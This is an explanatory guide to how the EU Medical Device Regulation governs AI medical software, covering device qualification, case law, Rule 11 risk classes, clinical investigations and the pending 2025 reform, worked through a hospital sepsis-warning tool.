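# Getting AI medical software approved and clinically tested under the EU Medical Device Regulation

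## What the Medical Device Regulation controls, and who decides

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), formally Regulation (EU) 2017/745, is the European Union law that sets the conditions for selling, using and testing medical devices. A related law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, covers laboratory tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body.

The MDR covers products that have little in common except a medical purpose. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to amend both laws, gives sticking plasters, wheelchairs, body scanners, pacemakers and medical apps as examples, and cites a World Health Organization estimate of two million kinds of device worldwide. Software is covered if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting a disease, whether or not it uses AI.

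The MDR applies directly in every member state, so hospitals across the EU work from the same text. But no single EU agency approves devices the way the Food and Drug Administration does in the United States. Certification bodies, national agencies and ethics committees each make some of the decisions, and much of the difficulty for a newcomer is knowing which of them to ask for what.

Suppose a team at a university hospital builds software that estimates the chance that a ward patient is developing sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. The software reads the patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and laboratory results from the electronic record. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software shows a warning beside the patient's name on the ward's screen. A nurse then examines the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether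 to order tests and start antibiotics.

### Permission to sell and permission to test

Under the MDR, the team needs permission to test its tool on patients to find out whether it works. If it does, the team needs a separate permission for wards to use it every day, perhaps in other hospitals too.

For everyday use, the permission is the CE mark, which the maker applies to show that a device meets EU law. Article 5 of the MDR allows a device onto the market, or into service, only if it complies with the regulation. "Putting into service" means making a device available to its final user, ready for use, for the first time. Under the same article, a device that a hospital makes and uses itself counts as put into service even though nobody sells it, but Article 5(5) exempts such devices from most of the regulation, on conditions. Once a device carries the CE mark, Article 24 bars member states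 from blocking its sale or use, with few exceptions, so the maker needs only one mark for the whole EU market.

The maker, not an authority, signs the declaration that a device conforms and affixes the CE mark. The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest, and the class determines how much outside checking must come first. For most class I devices, the maker's own assessment is enough. For higher classes, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must examine the device or the maker's quality system and issue a certificate. Rule 11, the classification rule for software, puts most tools that inform diagnosis or treatment above class I, so a developer of medical AI should expect to need a certificate.

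A product without a CE mark can lawfully reach patients in a clinical investigation, which the MDR defines as a systematic investigation involving one or more human subjects, undertaken to assess a device's safety or performance. This is possible because the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service expressly exclude the device being assessed, called an "investigational device". Under Article 21, member states must also not obstruct the device's supply to the investigators, provided the study meets the MDR's rules.

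The permission to test covers only one study, under one written plan, at the sites listed in the application. It lapses when the study ends, however good the results. If the ward leaves the sepsis tool switched on after that, the hospital needs a CE mark or the in-house exemption, even if the software hasn't changed.

A CE mark covers only a device's intended purpose, meaning the use that the maker states in the labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A study that tests a CE-marked sepsis tool for another purpose, such as predicting heart attacks, must follow the rules for investigational devices.

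Before affixing the CE mark, the maker must complete a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of all the clinical data on the device. A clinical investigation is one way to produce those data, and for a new kind of tool it may be the only convincing one. The separate permission to test allows the maker to run an investigation before the device has the mark. Without that permission, a maker could be unable to collect the patient data it needs to get the mark.

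### What each party decides

The **maker** (the MDR says "manufacturer") writes the intended purpose, on which most other decisions depend. For example, a team that describes its software as warning of sepsis in adult ward patients has largely settled the software's legal status, its class and the evidence it will need. The maker also makes the initial judgement on whether the product is a device and which class it belongs to. It compiles the technical file, carries out the clinical evaluation and is responsible for the product after release. The maker is usually a company, but it can be a hospital or university.

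A **notified body** decides whether the maker's evidence and quality system justify a certificate. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so the MDR sets rules to protect the body's independence. Notified bodies may not act as consultants to the makers they assess, and under Article 53 a maker may not apply to two of them at once for the same assessment. If the maker and notified body disagree about a device's class, a national authority decides. Notified bodies have no role in deciding whether a clinical investigation may start.

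The **sponsor** is responsible for starting and managing a clinical investigation and for arranging its funding. It writes the investigation plan, submits the application and reports serious adverse events. The maker is often also the sponsor, but a hospital that designs and runs a study of a company's product can be the sponsor instead. In the sepsis example, the hospital is both, so it is responsible for the software as maker and for the study as sponsor. It would be unwise to leave both sets of duties to the researcher leading the project.

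A national **competent authority** handles the sponsor's application. In Germany this is the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and in France it is the National Agency for the Safety of Medicines and Health Products. The authority weighs the remaining risks to participants against the expected benefits. How much it must do before the first patient can join depends on the device's class and on national law. It can later suspend a study, stop it or order changes. Competent authorities also oversee devices already on sale and can restrict or withdraw unsafe ones, but they do not issue the certificates that lead to a CE mark.

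An **ethics committee** reviews the study on behalf of the people in it. The MDR requires this review but leaves the committee's make-up and procedure largely to national law, so the process differs from country to country. Under Article 62 of the MDR, however, a study cannot go ahead if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that national law treats as valid for the whole member state.

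None of these decisions can replace another. A sponsor that has an ethics committee's approval must still apply to the competent authority, and the authority cannot override a committee's refusal. Even if the competent authority authorises a study of the sepsis tool, a notified body may find two years later that the results do not support the claims on the label. The notified body's certificate does not require any hospital to buy the tool or switch it on.

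The separation makes sense because judging whether a study is acceptable for the patients who join it is different from judging whether a product is good enough for everyone else, which usually takes more evidence. But it also means that teams have to prepare several files and follow several timetables, and no single office can promise the overall outcome. This burden is heaviest for small teams.

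The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the expert panels influence these decisions, but neither certifies products or authorises studies. The MDCG brings together the national competent authorities, is chaired by the Commission, and publishes guidance on how to interpret the MDR. The guidance is not legally binding, but a maker who departs from it should expect to explain why. The expert panels give opinions on notified bodies' assessments of certain high-risk devices. The European Medicines Agency has provided their secretariat since 2022.

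### The timetable from 2017 to 2028

The European Parliament and the Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws, adopted the MDR on 5 April 2017 to replace directives from 1990 and 1993. It has applied since 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Article 120 lets devices that were lawful under the earlier directives stay on sale for a transitional period, which a 2023 amendment extended to 31 December 2027 for higher-risk groups and 31 December 2028 for the others. Both extensions come with conditions, including that the manufacturer must not significantly change the device's design or intended purpose. This is awkward for developers who want to keep improving their software.

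The extension was an emergency measure, adopted because critical devices risked disappearing from the market. According to the European Commission, few notified bodies had been designated when the MDR took effect, many makers were unprepared, and the stricter rules covered existing products as well as new ones. By December 2025 member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the related regulation on laboratory tests. That eased the original shortage, but these totals don't measure how long makers wait or how many of the 51 have the staff to assess machine learning. In late 2025 the Commission still found certification timelines too unpredictable and practice inconsistent across the EU.

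The sepsis tool does not benefit from the transition because it is new, but the transition may still affect the hospital as a customer. A competing product that went on sale in 2019 may still rest on an assessment under the old directives, which can be legal until the end of 2028. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the CE mark alone which set of rules a product has met.

### Where the 2025 proposal stands

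On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amending the MDR and the parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics (COM(2025) 1023). *Medical devices*, a summary for the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), traces the proposal to an official evaluation that found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays before patients get devices. The evaluation also found that the existing rules had made devices safer and better-performing and had increased transparency. The Commission therefore presents the reform as a simplification that keeps the basic design, in which member states hold responsibilities and notified bodies check devices.

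According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (progress report, 5 June 2026), the proposal came without a full impact assessment because the key features of the law would stay the same. It was accompanied by the evaluation and an estimate of cost savings. Lawmakers therefore have less information about how the changes might together affect safety than about how much they might save.

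Parliament and the Council must agree on one text before the rules change. Parliament's Committee on Public Health leads its work on the proposal, and the German member Oliver Schenk is in charge of the file. The committee approved its version between June and early December 2026, keeping most of the Commission's text with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

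The full Parliament votes next, but the date is less clear. In June the Council of the EU expected Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027. On 25 November, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), from the Spanish health news site Redacción Médica, reported a vote in December. This may be the committee's vote, in which case the Council's estimate still holds for the full Parliament. If it is the full Parliament's vote, it is now some weeks earlier than the Council expected.

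The governments were further behind in June. Their officials had almost finished a first reading of the articles, and the Council of the EU judged that the text needed more work before ministers could adopt a "general approach", the Council's agreed position for negotiations with Parliament. Most delegations liked the aims, but several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications and wanted to balance checks before sale with monitoring afterwards. Others doubted a plan for experts from the Commission and other member states to take part in supervising notified bodies, or feared that lower fees for small makers would weaken those bodies' finances. Several delegations supported limiting how far the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to medical devices.

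Ireland, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, set out to secure a general approach, according to the digital health news site Pulse+IT. Health ministers are due to meet in Brussels on 8 December 2026, according to the Irish Presidency's calendar entry *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Health)*. Even if they reach an agreement there, negotiations with Parliament and formal adoption would still have to follow, and the changes would apply only from the dates set in the final text. A sponsor who applies this winter to test the sepsis tool therefore does so under the current MDR.

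## Deciding whether an AI tool is a medical device

Article 2(1) of the MDR, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), lists the medical purposes that determine whether software is a medical device. For disease, these are diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment and alleviation, and the list for injury and disability is similar. The article also covers investigating or modifying the anatomy or a bodily process, and providing information from samples such as blood or tissue. However, software that relies mainly on sample results usually falls under the diagnostics regulation instead.

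Many AI tools estimate what will happen to a patient rather than what is wrong now. The 1993 directive that the MDR replaced did not list prediction or prognosis as medical purposes, so a maker could at least argue that a forecast was neither diagnosis nor monitoring. That argument no longer works because the MDR lists both prediction and prognosis.

The definition doesn't mention how the software works. A spreadsheet that adds up points to warn of sepsis is a device, and so is a neural network that does the same job, but a large language model that drafts staff rosters is not. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11, also expressly rules out the risk of harm as a criterion for whether software is a device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the maker works out the device's class.

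### Where the intended purpose comes from

Under Article 2(12), a tool's intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer says in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, not only in the paragraph headed "Intended purpose". A website that invites other hospitals to "catch sepsis hours earlier" is promotional material, so that claim counts toward the intended purpose whatever the manual says.

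Grant applications and study protocols matter even though they are not on that list. A tool under development usually has no label or manual yet, so these documents are the first written record of what it is for. An official judging the tool's status will naturally read them as evidence. The protocol's aims are also likely to reappear in the clinical evaluation, which is on the list, because the study supplies the data for it.

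Suppose the sepsis team describes its software in the hospital's IT register as "a research dashboard displaying routine data". In its grant application, the team promises earlier detection of sepsis, and in its protocol, it plans to measure the time until patients receive antibiotics. The application and protocol describe a medical purpose, and the register entry will not outweigh them. The researcher who wrote the application may never have thought of it as a regulatory document.

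Overstating a tool's purpose also causes problems. Article 7 forbids makers from misleading users by claiming functions that a device lacks or suggesting uses outside the purpose covered by its conformity assessment. The Medical Device Coordination Group says makers also need clinical evidence for every medical claim. A team should therefore agree on one accurate sentence stating what the tool does, for whom, and who will use it, and include that sentence in every document.

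### The decision steps

MDCG 2019-11 turns the legal definition into a series of questions. The European Commission announced the current version, rev.1, on 17 June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). The Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* presents the same questions as a one-page flow chart, and the Dutch research-ethics body CCMO refers investigators to it.

1. **Is it software?** The group means a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data. Every AI tool passes.
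2. **Does it belong to another device?** Some software operates a piece of medical hardware or serves as an accessory to it. The MDR then covers the software together with that device, or as an accessory. This step also catches the products in Annex XVI, which have no medical purpose but resemble medical devices.
3. **Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or search them?** Compressing data without loss doesn't count as doing more.
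4. **Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?**
5. **Is its purpose one of the medical purposes in the law?**

Software that reaches the third step must get a "yes" there and at both later steps to be a device in its own right.

Few products built on language models will fall outside the regulation at the third step. "Simple search" means retrieving records by matching search terms, as a library catalogue does. If a tool searches using natural-language processing, and the search contributes to a medical purpose, the group no longer regards it as simple.

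At the fourth step, the group excludes software that only aggregates population data, presents general treatment pathways or supports epidemiological studies. A model that forecasts how many sepsis cases the hospital will see next month is therefore outside the MDR. If the model also predicts which patients will develop sepsis, it moves to the fifth step, where "prediction of disease" counts as a medical purpose.

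Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the definition. It has done so for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs.

### The Snitem ruling

In November 2014 the French government issued a decree requiring certification of all software that helps doctors prescribe. The national health authority was to set the certification scheme, which covered cost-effective prescribing as well as safety. Snitem, a trade association for device companies, and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul parts of the decree. They argued that some of this software was already a CE-marked medical device, and that France could not impose a further requirement on such a device. The French government replied that ICCA, the Philips program at issue, was not a medical device, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance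 on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017).

The Conseil d'État referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered it in the *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, case C-329/16, usually called Snitem. Minssen, Mimler and Mak treat it as the Court's first decision on the subject in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*.

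The Court first held that the maker's purpose for the software must be specifically medical, so use in a medical setting is not enough. Software meets that condition if it compares a patient's own data with the drugs the doctor is considering and automatically looks for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Software does not meet it if it only archives, collects and transmits data, shows the doctor the generic name of a drug, or displays the contraindications that the drug's manufacturer lists in its instructions.

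The court then considered whether a device must act directly in or on the body, and ruled that it need not. EU lawmakers had deliberately included software in the definition of a medical device, and requiring direct action would have excluded much of it.

So the prescribing software counted as a medical device for the function that used patient data. That function needed a CE mark and, once it had one, could circulate in the EU without an additional national certificate. If a program has both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the mark, and the manufacturer must identify the boundaries between them.

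In practice, software is a medical device if it gives advice about a particular patient, but not if it only serves as a reference work. For example, a warning that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure is reference material when a doctor looks it up, but software that matches the warning to a patient's latest kidney results is a device. This is true even if the doctor makes the final decision, as the doctors using the software in Snitem did. The Court was interpreting the 1993 directive, but the distinction it relied on, between specifically medical and general-purpose software, is now in recital 19 of the MDR.

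On 2 July 2026 the Court returned to the definition, this time under the MDR, in a case about hospital identification wristbands (C-427/24, *Diagramm Halbach*). According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device?*, a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and it is objectively capable of achieving that purpose. Sidley, another law firm, also reports that the assessment covers both what the product objectively does and what the maker intends. A product that does nothing medical is therefore not a device, even if its maker labels it as medical.

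### Four tools and their verdicts

An appointment scheduler is not a medical device, because the Medical Device Coordination Group places hospital systems for admissions, scheduling and billing outside the MDR. This holds even if the scheduler uses machine learning to predict who will miss an appointment, since filling clinic slots is not a medical purpose. But the scheduler becomes a device if it moves patients up the list because their records suggest they are getting worse. The group treats a laboratory module that uses patient data to judge how critical tests are and reorders the queue as a device, and the same reasoning applies here.

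A note-writing assistant that only transcribes the consultation is not a medical device under the current guidance, which counts speech-to-text among communication systems based on general-purpose software. This classification is open to dispute. In the peer-reviewed article *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, Blatti (2025) argues that speech-recognition and record-summarising tools can be devices even though they never name a disease, because doctors base diagnoses on their output.

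Blatti also gives reasons to worry about errors. In one study of 450 clinical notes written by language models, 1.47% of the sentences contained invented content, and 44% of those errors were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. But the guidance excludes risk as a test, so error rates can't determine whether a tool is a medical device. What the tool does with the conversation is more relevant. Writing down every word is close to transmission, but choosing which symptoms belong in the note is interpretation, and a team whose product does that should not rely on the conclusion about transcription tools. The maker of TORTUS, a British product that extracts clinically relevant information and arranges it into notes and letters, has already registered it as a class I device under UK law.

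**A note-writing assistant that also suggests diagnoses** is a device. It combines medical knowledge with one patient's data to recommend a diagnosis, which matches the group's description of decision-support software almost word for word. The maker may try to keep the transcription module outside the MDR, as Snitem allows. But if the suggestions depend on the transcript, the maker must still show that transcription errors, such as a misheard "no allergies", do not make the suggestions unsafe.

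**The sepsis tool** is also a device. It is software that doesn't drive any hardware, and it calculates a new estimate from a named patient's stored data to predict or detect a disease. The guidance gives a similar example of a risk score, calculated from breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, that triggers care to help avoid transfers to intensive care. The group puts that score under the MDR even when a user adds laboratory results, provided those results are not decisive. The hospital's tool also reads laboratory results, so the team should record how much they contribute to the estimate. If they turned out to be decisive, the diagnostics regulation would apply.

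### The general chatbot and its disclaimer

The hardest case is a general chatbot that a doctor asks for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The chatbot does everything the note-writing assistant did when it suggested diagnoses, but under current law it is probably not a device, provided its developer really offers it for general use. Recital 19 excludes general-purpose software "even when used in a healthcare setting", and a doctor's question does not change what the developer intended the software for.

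Developers reinforce this position with disclaimers. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on health data that users upload, and stated that the product was "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". According to Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026), that sentence places the product firmly among wellness tools. Blatti's reading of the MDR supports the approach, though without enthusiasm. Blatti writes that the rules give no weight to how people actually use software, and so let makers choose the legal framework that suits them.

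Some think a product's function, rather than its stated purpose, should decide whether it is a medical device. In February 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on language models with companies, clinicians, academics and patient representatives. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates considered a stated intention or a simple disclaimer insufficient, and wanted a product's status to depend on its functionality and risks. These were the delegates' opinions about UK law, not the regulator's policy. The Austrian law firm DORDA takes a similar position on EU law in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, arguing that a chatbot that performs even partly like a medical device should be regulated as one. In its view, a developer can avoid this only by technically preventing the chatbot from making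 medical statements, which is difficult with a language model.

The first view fits the text of the MDR better, and *Diagramm Halbach* does not overturn it. As the two law firms describe the ruling, it requires capability in addition to intention. A leading chatbot can produce a list of diagnoses, so any dispute would be about what its developer intends.

A disclaimer is only one of the statements that count towards the intended purpose. If a developer disclaims diagnosis in its terms of use and then advertises the chatbot to hospitals with a film of a doctor diagnosing a patient, it has declared two purposes, and Article 2(12) does not give priority to the disclaimer. Similarly, ChatGPT Health is harder to classify than an ordinary chatbot because its developer built it specifically to work with personal health data. Neither Snitem nor the wristband case involved a chatbot, and the question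 will stay open until a court or the Commission decides it.

The delegates in London also tried to classify software by its wording, which would be a poor guide for an EU developer. They did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, but thought that "You have this disease" probably made the software a device. The Medical Device Coordination Group counts software as a device if its information "may suggest or exclude medical conditions", and telling someone they may have a disease suggests a condition.

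Under the MDR, a maker first defines a tool's use, then estimates, reduces and monitors the risks of that use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that language models fit this sequence poorly because a provider can adapt a general system to a medical task, such as answering questions about lung cancer. The legal scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten points to the growing reliance on tools such as ChatGPT in medicine, in a commentary summarised in Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025). A small developer who honestly declares a medical purpose must comply fully with the MDR, while the provider of a general chatbot that answers the same questions may not have to comply at all.

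A hospital shouldn't rely much on the developer's disclaimer. If its IT department connects a general model to the patient record, instructs it to list likely diagnoses and makes the combined product available to the wards, the hospital has itself given that product a medical purpose. It then has a manufacturer's responsibilities, possibly reduced by the exemption for hospital-built tools. A research team that writes a protocol to test a chatbot's diagnoses on current patients should also assume that it is testing a device.

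### How teams get this wrong

Article 2(1) does not exempt tools that are free, that are "only research", or whose every output is checked by a clinician, though teams commonly cite these facts as grounds for exemption. Under Snitem, software can be a device even if a clinician checks its output. The MDR's definition of making a device available covers supply free of charge, and a tool being tested in a clinical investigation is still a device.

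Other teams classify their software correctly at first, but a feature added a year later makes that classification wrong. For example, a documentation tool might start suggesting tests, or a wellness coach might start explaining users' blood results. At the MHRA workshop, the digital health provider Numan asked when explaining blood results would make its health coach a device. Delegates thought the boundary was probably the use of personal medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. The Medical Device Coordination Group warns that added functions can turn ordinary software into a device, so a team needs to repeat the decision steps before each release that adds a clinical function.

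The wording used to describe an AI tool often reveals a medical purpose. Workshop delegates listed verbs that tend to imply one, including "assess", "diagnose", "estimate", "screen" and "reduce", but cautioned that no single word is decisive. They also advised against names such as "Clinical Companion" for tools that are not clinical.

The first outsider to notice that a hospital team's software may be a medical device is likely to be someone reading the study application, such as an ethics committee member who asks why a "dashboard" study measures deaths from sepsis. For products already in use, the delegates expected customer reviews to reveal unintended uses and suggested that outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors". A competitor that has paid for its own certificate also has a reason to complain to the authority. If the authority concludes that the software is a device, the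 team may have put it into service without a CE mark, which Article 5 forbids unless the in-house exemption applies.

A team that decides its tool is not a medical device should write down its reasoning step by step, with the date and software version. The workshop delegates proposed that makers of borderline products publish this reasoning as a "disqualification statement". EU law doesn't require one, but the reasoning is more convincing if it was written down before anyone complained.

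### The proposed expert opinion

A developer unsure whether its software is a medical device currently has no right to a ruling at EU level. Member states decide case by case whether a product falls under the MDR. Under Article 4, the Commission can decide for the whole EU, either at a member state's request or on its own initiative, after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group. A hospital can ask its national authority for advice, but an authority in another country may reach a different conclusion about the same software.

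The European Commission's 2025 proposal would add an Article 4a that lets a manufacturer or "a developer of a product" ask an expert panel whether the product is a device. National authorities, notified bodies and the Commission could also ask. The word "developer" is useful to a university team that does not yet see itself as a manufacturer. An applicant who believes the product is a device would also have to propose a risk class.

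The applicant would have to give the panel's opinion "utmost consideration" but would not have to follow it. A member state could then ask the Commission for a binding decision. The authorities would publish the opinions without confidential details. Over time, these opinions could give developers of language models the worked examples that the guidance lacks. The draft requires an opinion "without undue delay" but leaves any fixed timetable to later rules, so it is unclear how fast the panels would answer.

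## The risk class of AI software

Once the hospital team has concluded that its sepsis tool is a medical device, it must work out the tool's risk class, which affects the study application and certification. The class again depends on the intended purpose, so two programs with identical code can belong to different classes.

Annex VIII of the MDR sets out 22 classification rules. The rules for powered devices mostly concern energy or substances that pass between the device and the patient. But according to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the risk of software usually comes from information that is wrong, incomplete or late. Lawmakers added Rule 11 to deal with this risk.

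### Rule 11, clause by clause

Rule 11 mostly concerns software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration of someone's health.

The words "may cause" in the rule are hard to apply because an assessor with enough imagination can trace a path from almost any medical decision to a death. The Medical Device Coordination Group therefore suggests assuming that the software has given wrong information, then asking whether a decision based on it is "reasonably likely" to do that degree of harm. A tool should go into class III if it could plausibly lead to the harm that defines that class, but not if that would take a freak chain of events.

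Under a separate clause, software that monitors processes in the body is class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. The group counts breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, body temperature, blood gases and brain function as vital. Software that continuously monitors vital signs in intensive care is therefore class IIb, while software that takes the same readings at a routine check-up is class IIa. The group reserves this clause for software that only monitors, because most monitoring software also informs decisions and so comes under the main clause.

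All other software is class I.

If several rules or clauses fit the same product, the maker must apply the strictest. So a maker can't keep a tool out of class III by choosing the monitoring clause, which goes no higher than class IIb.

### Software that controls other devices

Software that only operates a piece of hardware and has no medical purpose of its own takes the hardware's class. If the software also has its own medical purpose, the maker classifies it by that purpose, but its class can't be lower than the hardware's. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives the example of a program that controls a laser scanner and analyses its images for melanoma, a skin cancer. The scanner is class IIa, but the software is class III because it diagnoses cancer.

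Rule 22 puts "closed-loop" systems in class III. These are devices that treat a patient and contain a diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment. One example is an automated external defibrillator, which analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether to deliver a shock. The group applies the same rule to software that treats depression and adapts the therapy to its own diagnostic findings. If a specialist reads the findings and chooses the therapy, the software is in class IIa, two classes lower. A sepsis tool that only warns staff is not a closed-loop system. If a later version started an antibiotic infusion without waiting for a doctor, the team would have to consider Rule 22.

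Rule 15 occasionally matters too, because it puts software for contraception in class IIb. An app that estimates fertile days to help a user conceive is in class I, according to the group, even though both may use the same calculation.

### The matrix in the guidance

To make Rule 11 easier to apply, the Medical Device Coordination Group borrowed a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The framework dates from 2014 and combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the weight of the software's information. The group matched each combination to an MDR class:

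| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The group's examples put acute stroke and cancer in the critical row and depression in the serious row. The IMDRF counts migraine prediction and cholesterol management as non-serious, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies.

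The columns are harder to tell apart. Under the IMDRF definitions that COCIR quotes, software "drives" clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment by helping with treatment or diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or identifying early signs of a disease. It "informs" clinical management if it offers options or brings information together without triggering immediate or near-term action.

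The Medical Device Coordination Group puts software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms in class IIb, because it diagnoses a serious condition. It puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for a cancer patient in a lower class, IIa, because that software only informs the doctor's choice. But the group calls its matrix illustrative, and Rule 11 does not mention driving or informing. A bad choice of chemotherapy could plausibly kill the patient, so someone who reads the rule literally could put the ranking software in class III.

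### Three tools in three classes

A phone app forecasts migraine attacks from a user's diary of sleep, meals and symptoms, so that the user can take a tablet in time. The forecast informs a treatment decision, so the app is at least class IIa. A wrong forecast leads to an unnecessary tablet or an untreated headache, and neither is likely to cause a serious deterioration, so the app stays in **class IIa**. This is the lowest class in the matrix, but the maker still needs a notified body.

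The note-writing assistant that suggests diagnoses, which is a device according to section 2, is harder to classify. Suppose its maker sells it to family doctors for all kinds of patients. Some of those patients will have a heart attack or meningitis, so the critical row applies unless the maker limits the intended purpose to milder complaints. The maker could then argue that a list of possible diagnoses only informs the doctor, as the chemotherapy ranking does, which would make the assistant class IIa. But the IMDRF definition of driving clinical management also includes helping a doctor reach a diagnosis, which would make it **class IIb**. IIb is the safer answer because a doctor may well order the next test based on the list.

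Software that analyses brain scans to diagnose suspected stroke for an emergency team is **class III**. Stroke is a critical condition, and a false negative could lead doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who then dies or is permanently disabled. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives a nearly identical example. Rule 11 does not lower the class when a radiologist also looks at the scan.

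### Why the sepsis tool could be IIb or III

The sepsis tool uses bedside readings that are all vital parameters and can signal immediate danger. If the tool only monitored them, it would be class IIb. But it also combines them with laboratory results to estimate the chance of a disease, so the team must check whether the main clause of Rule 11 leads to a higher class.

Sepsis is life-threatening, so the tool belongs in the critical row. The team can rule out the "informs" column because nurses respond to a warning by going to the bedside, which is a near-term action. The tool is therefore class IIb if it drives clinical management and class III if it diagnoses.

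An assessor who favours class IIb would first point out that the sepsis tool's warning prompts an examination but doesn't confirm a diagnosis or name a treatment. Prompting an examination is close to "identify early signs", part of the IMDRF's description of driving clinical management. The Medical Device Coordination Group also places a comparable app, which detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician, in class IIb if the information guides the diagnosis. A false alarm from the sepsis tool would lead to an examination and perhaps some blood tests.

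An assessor could argue for class III because the tool may miss a patient with sepsis. A nurse who sees no warning beside the patient's name may wait until the next round, and a delay in treating sepsis can be fatal. The assessor would conclude that the tool has contributed to a decision that may cause death, which is the test in the rule's text. They could also point out that the matrix is only guidance, and that the group's stroke example is class III even though doctors still make the treatment decision.

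Both assessors could be competent and have read the same documents. They disagree about whether to judge the tool's risk by the warnings it gives or by the cases where it gives none, and about how far non-binding guidance can justify a less strict reading of the law.

The team can influence the risk class through the wording of the intended purpose and through how the ward works. "Detects sepsis" sounds like diagnosis, while "identifies ward patients who need prompt assessment for possible sepsis" describes driving clinical management. If nurses keep making their usual rounds, a patient whose sepsis the software misses still gets the care that every patient had before, so it is harder to argue that the software is reasonably likely to cause a death. If the hospital cuts the rounds because it relies on the software, the case for class III becomes strong, regardless of the label's wording.

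Current guidance supports class IIb better than class III for a tool that adds to normal observation. The team should write down its reasoning, including what happens to a patient the tool misses, and have a plan in case the notified body insists on class III.

Product registrations suggest that class III is rare for software of this kind. In April 2026, COCIR found only three class III software items in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and take their class from the implant. But this is weak evidence about how assessors would treat a sepsis tool, because the EU was still phasing in the database and makers may word their intended purposes to avoid class III.

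### Why so little software is class I

Diagnostic software is almost never class I, because the main clause of Rule 11 is so broad. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that all medical device software works by providing information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment, so the clause generally applies even to software that only estimates someone's risk of developing a disease. The group's matrix has no class I box. Its class I examples include the conception app and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating, neither of which diagnoses anything.

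This was a large change for makers. Most medical apps were class I under the German law that preceded the MDR, according to *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, warns that Rule 11 could further weaken Europe's capacity for innovation.

A German court has since taken a broad view of the rule. The case concerned an app through which users send photographs of skin changes to medical specialists, fill in a questionnaire about their medical history and exchange messages with them. The applicant argued that the app belonged at least in class IIa and sought an interim order to keep it off the market until it was certified, according to the law firm CMS in *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*. The Regional Court of Hamburg held on 10 January 2024 that the app did not belong in class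 IIa or above, but the Higher Regional Court reversed that result on 20 June 2024 (case 3 U 3/24). It held that nobody may make the app available without certification in class IIa, IIb or III, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

The app collected the photographs and passed them on without analysing them, and the specialist made the diagnosis. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen* (2024), a statement from a German digital health association, therefore called the ruling an obstacle to digital medicine. The law firm A&O Shearman also sees strong arguments against the decision. Because the app only forwards information that the patient provides, critics fear that the court's reasoning would put every communication program that carries diagnostic information in class IIa. The firm adds that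 Rule 11 must be read together with Article 51(1) of the MDR, under which a device's class depends on its inherent risks as well as its intended purpose.

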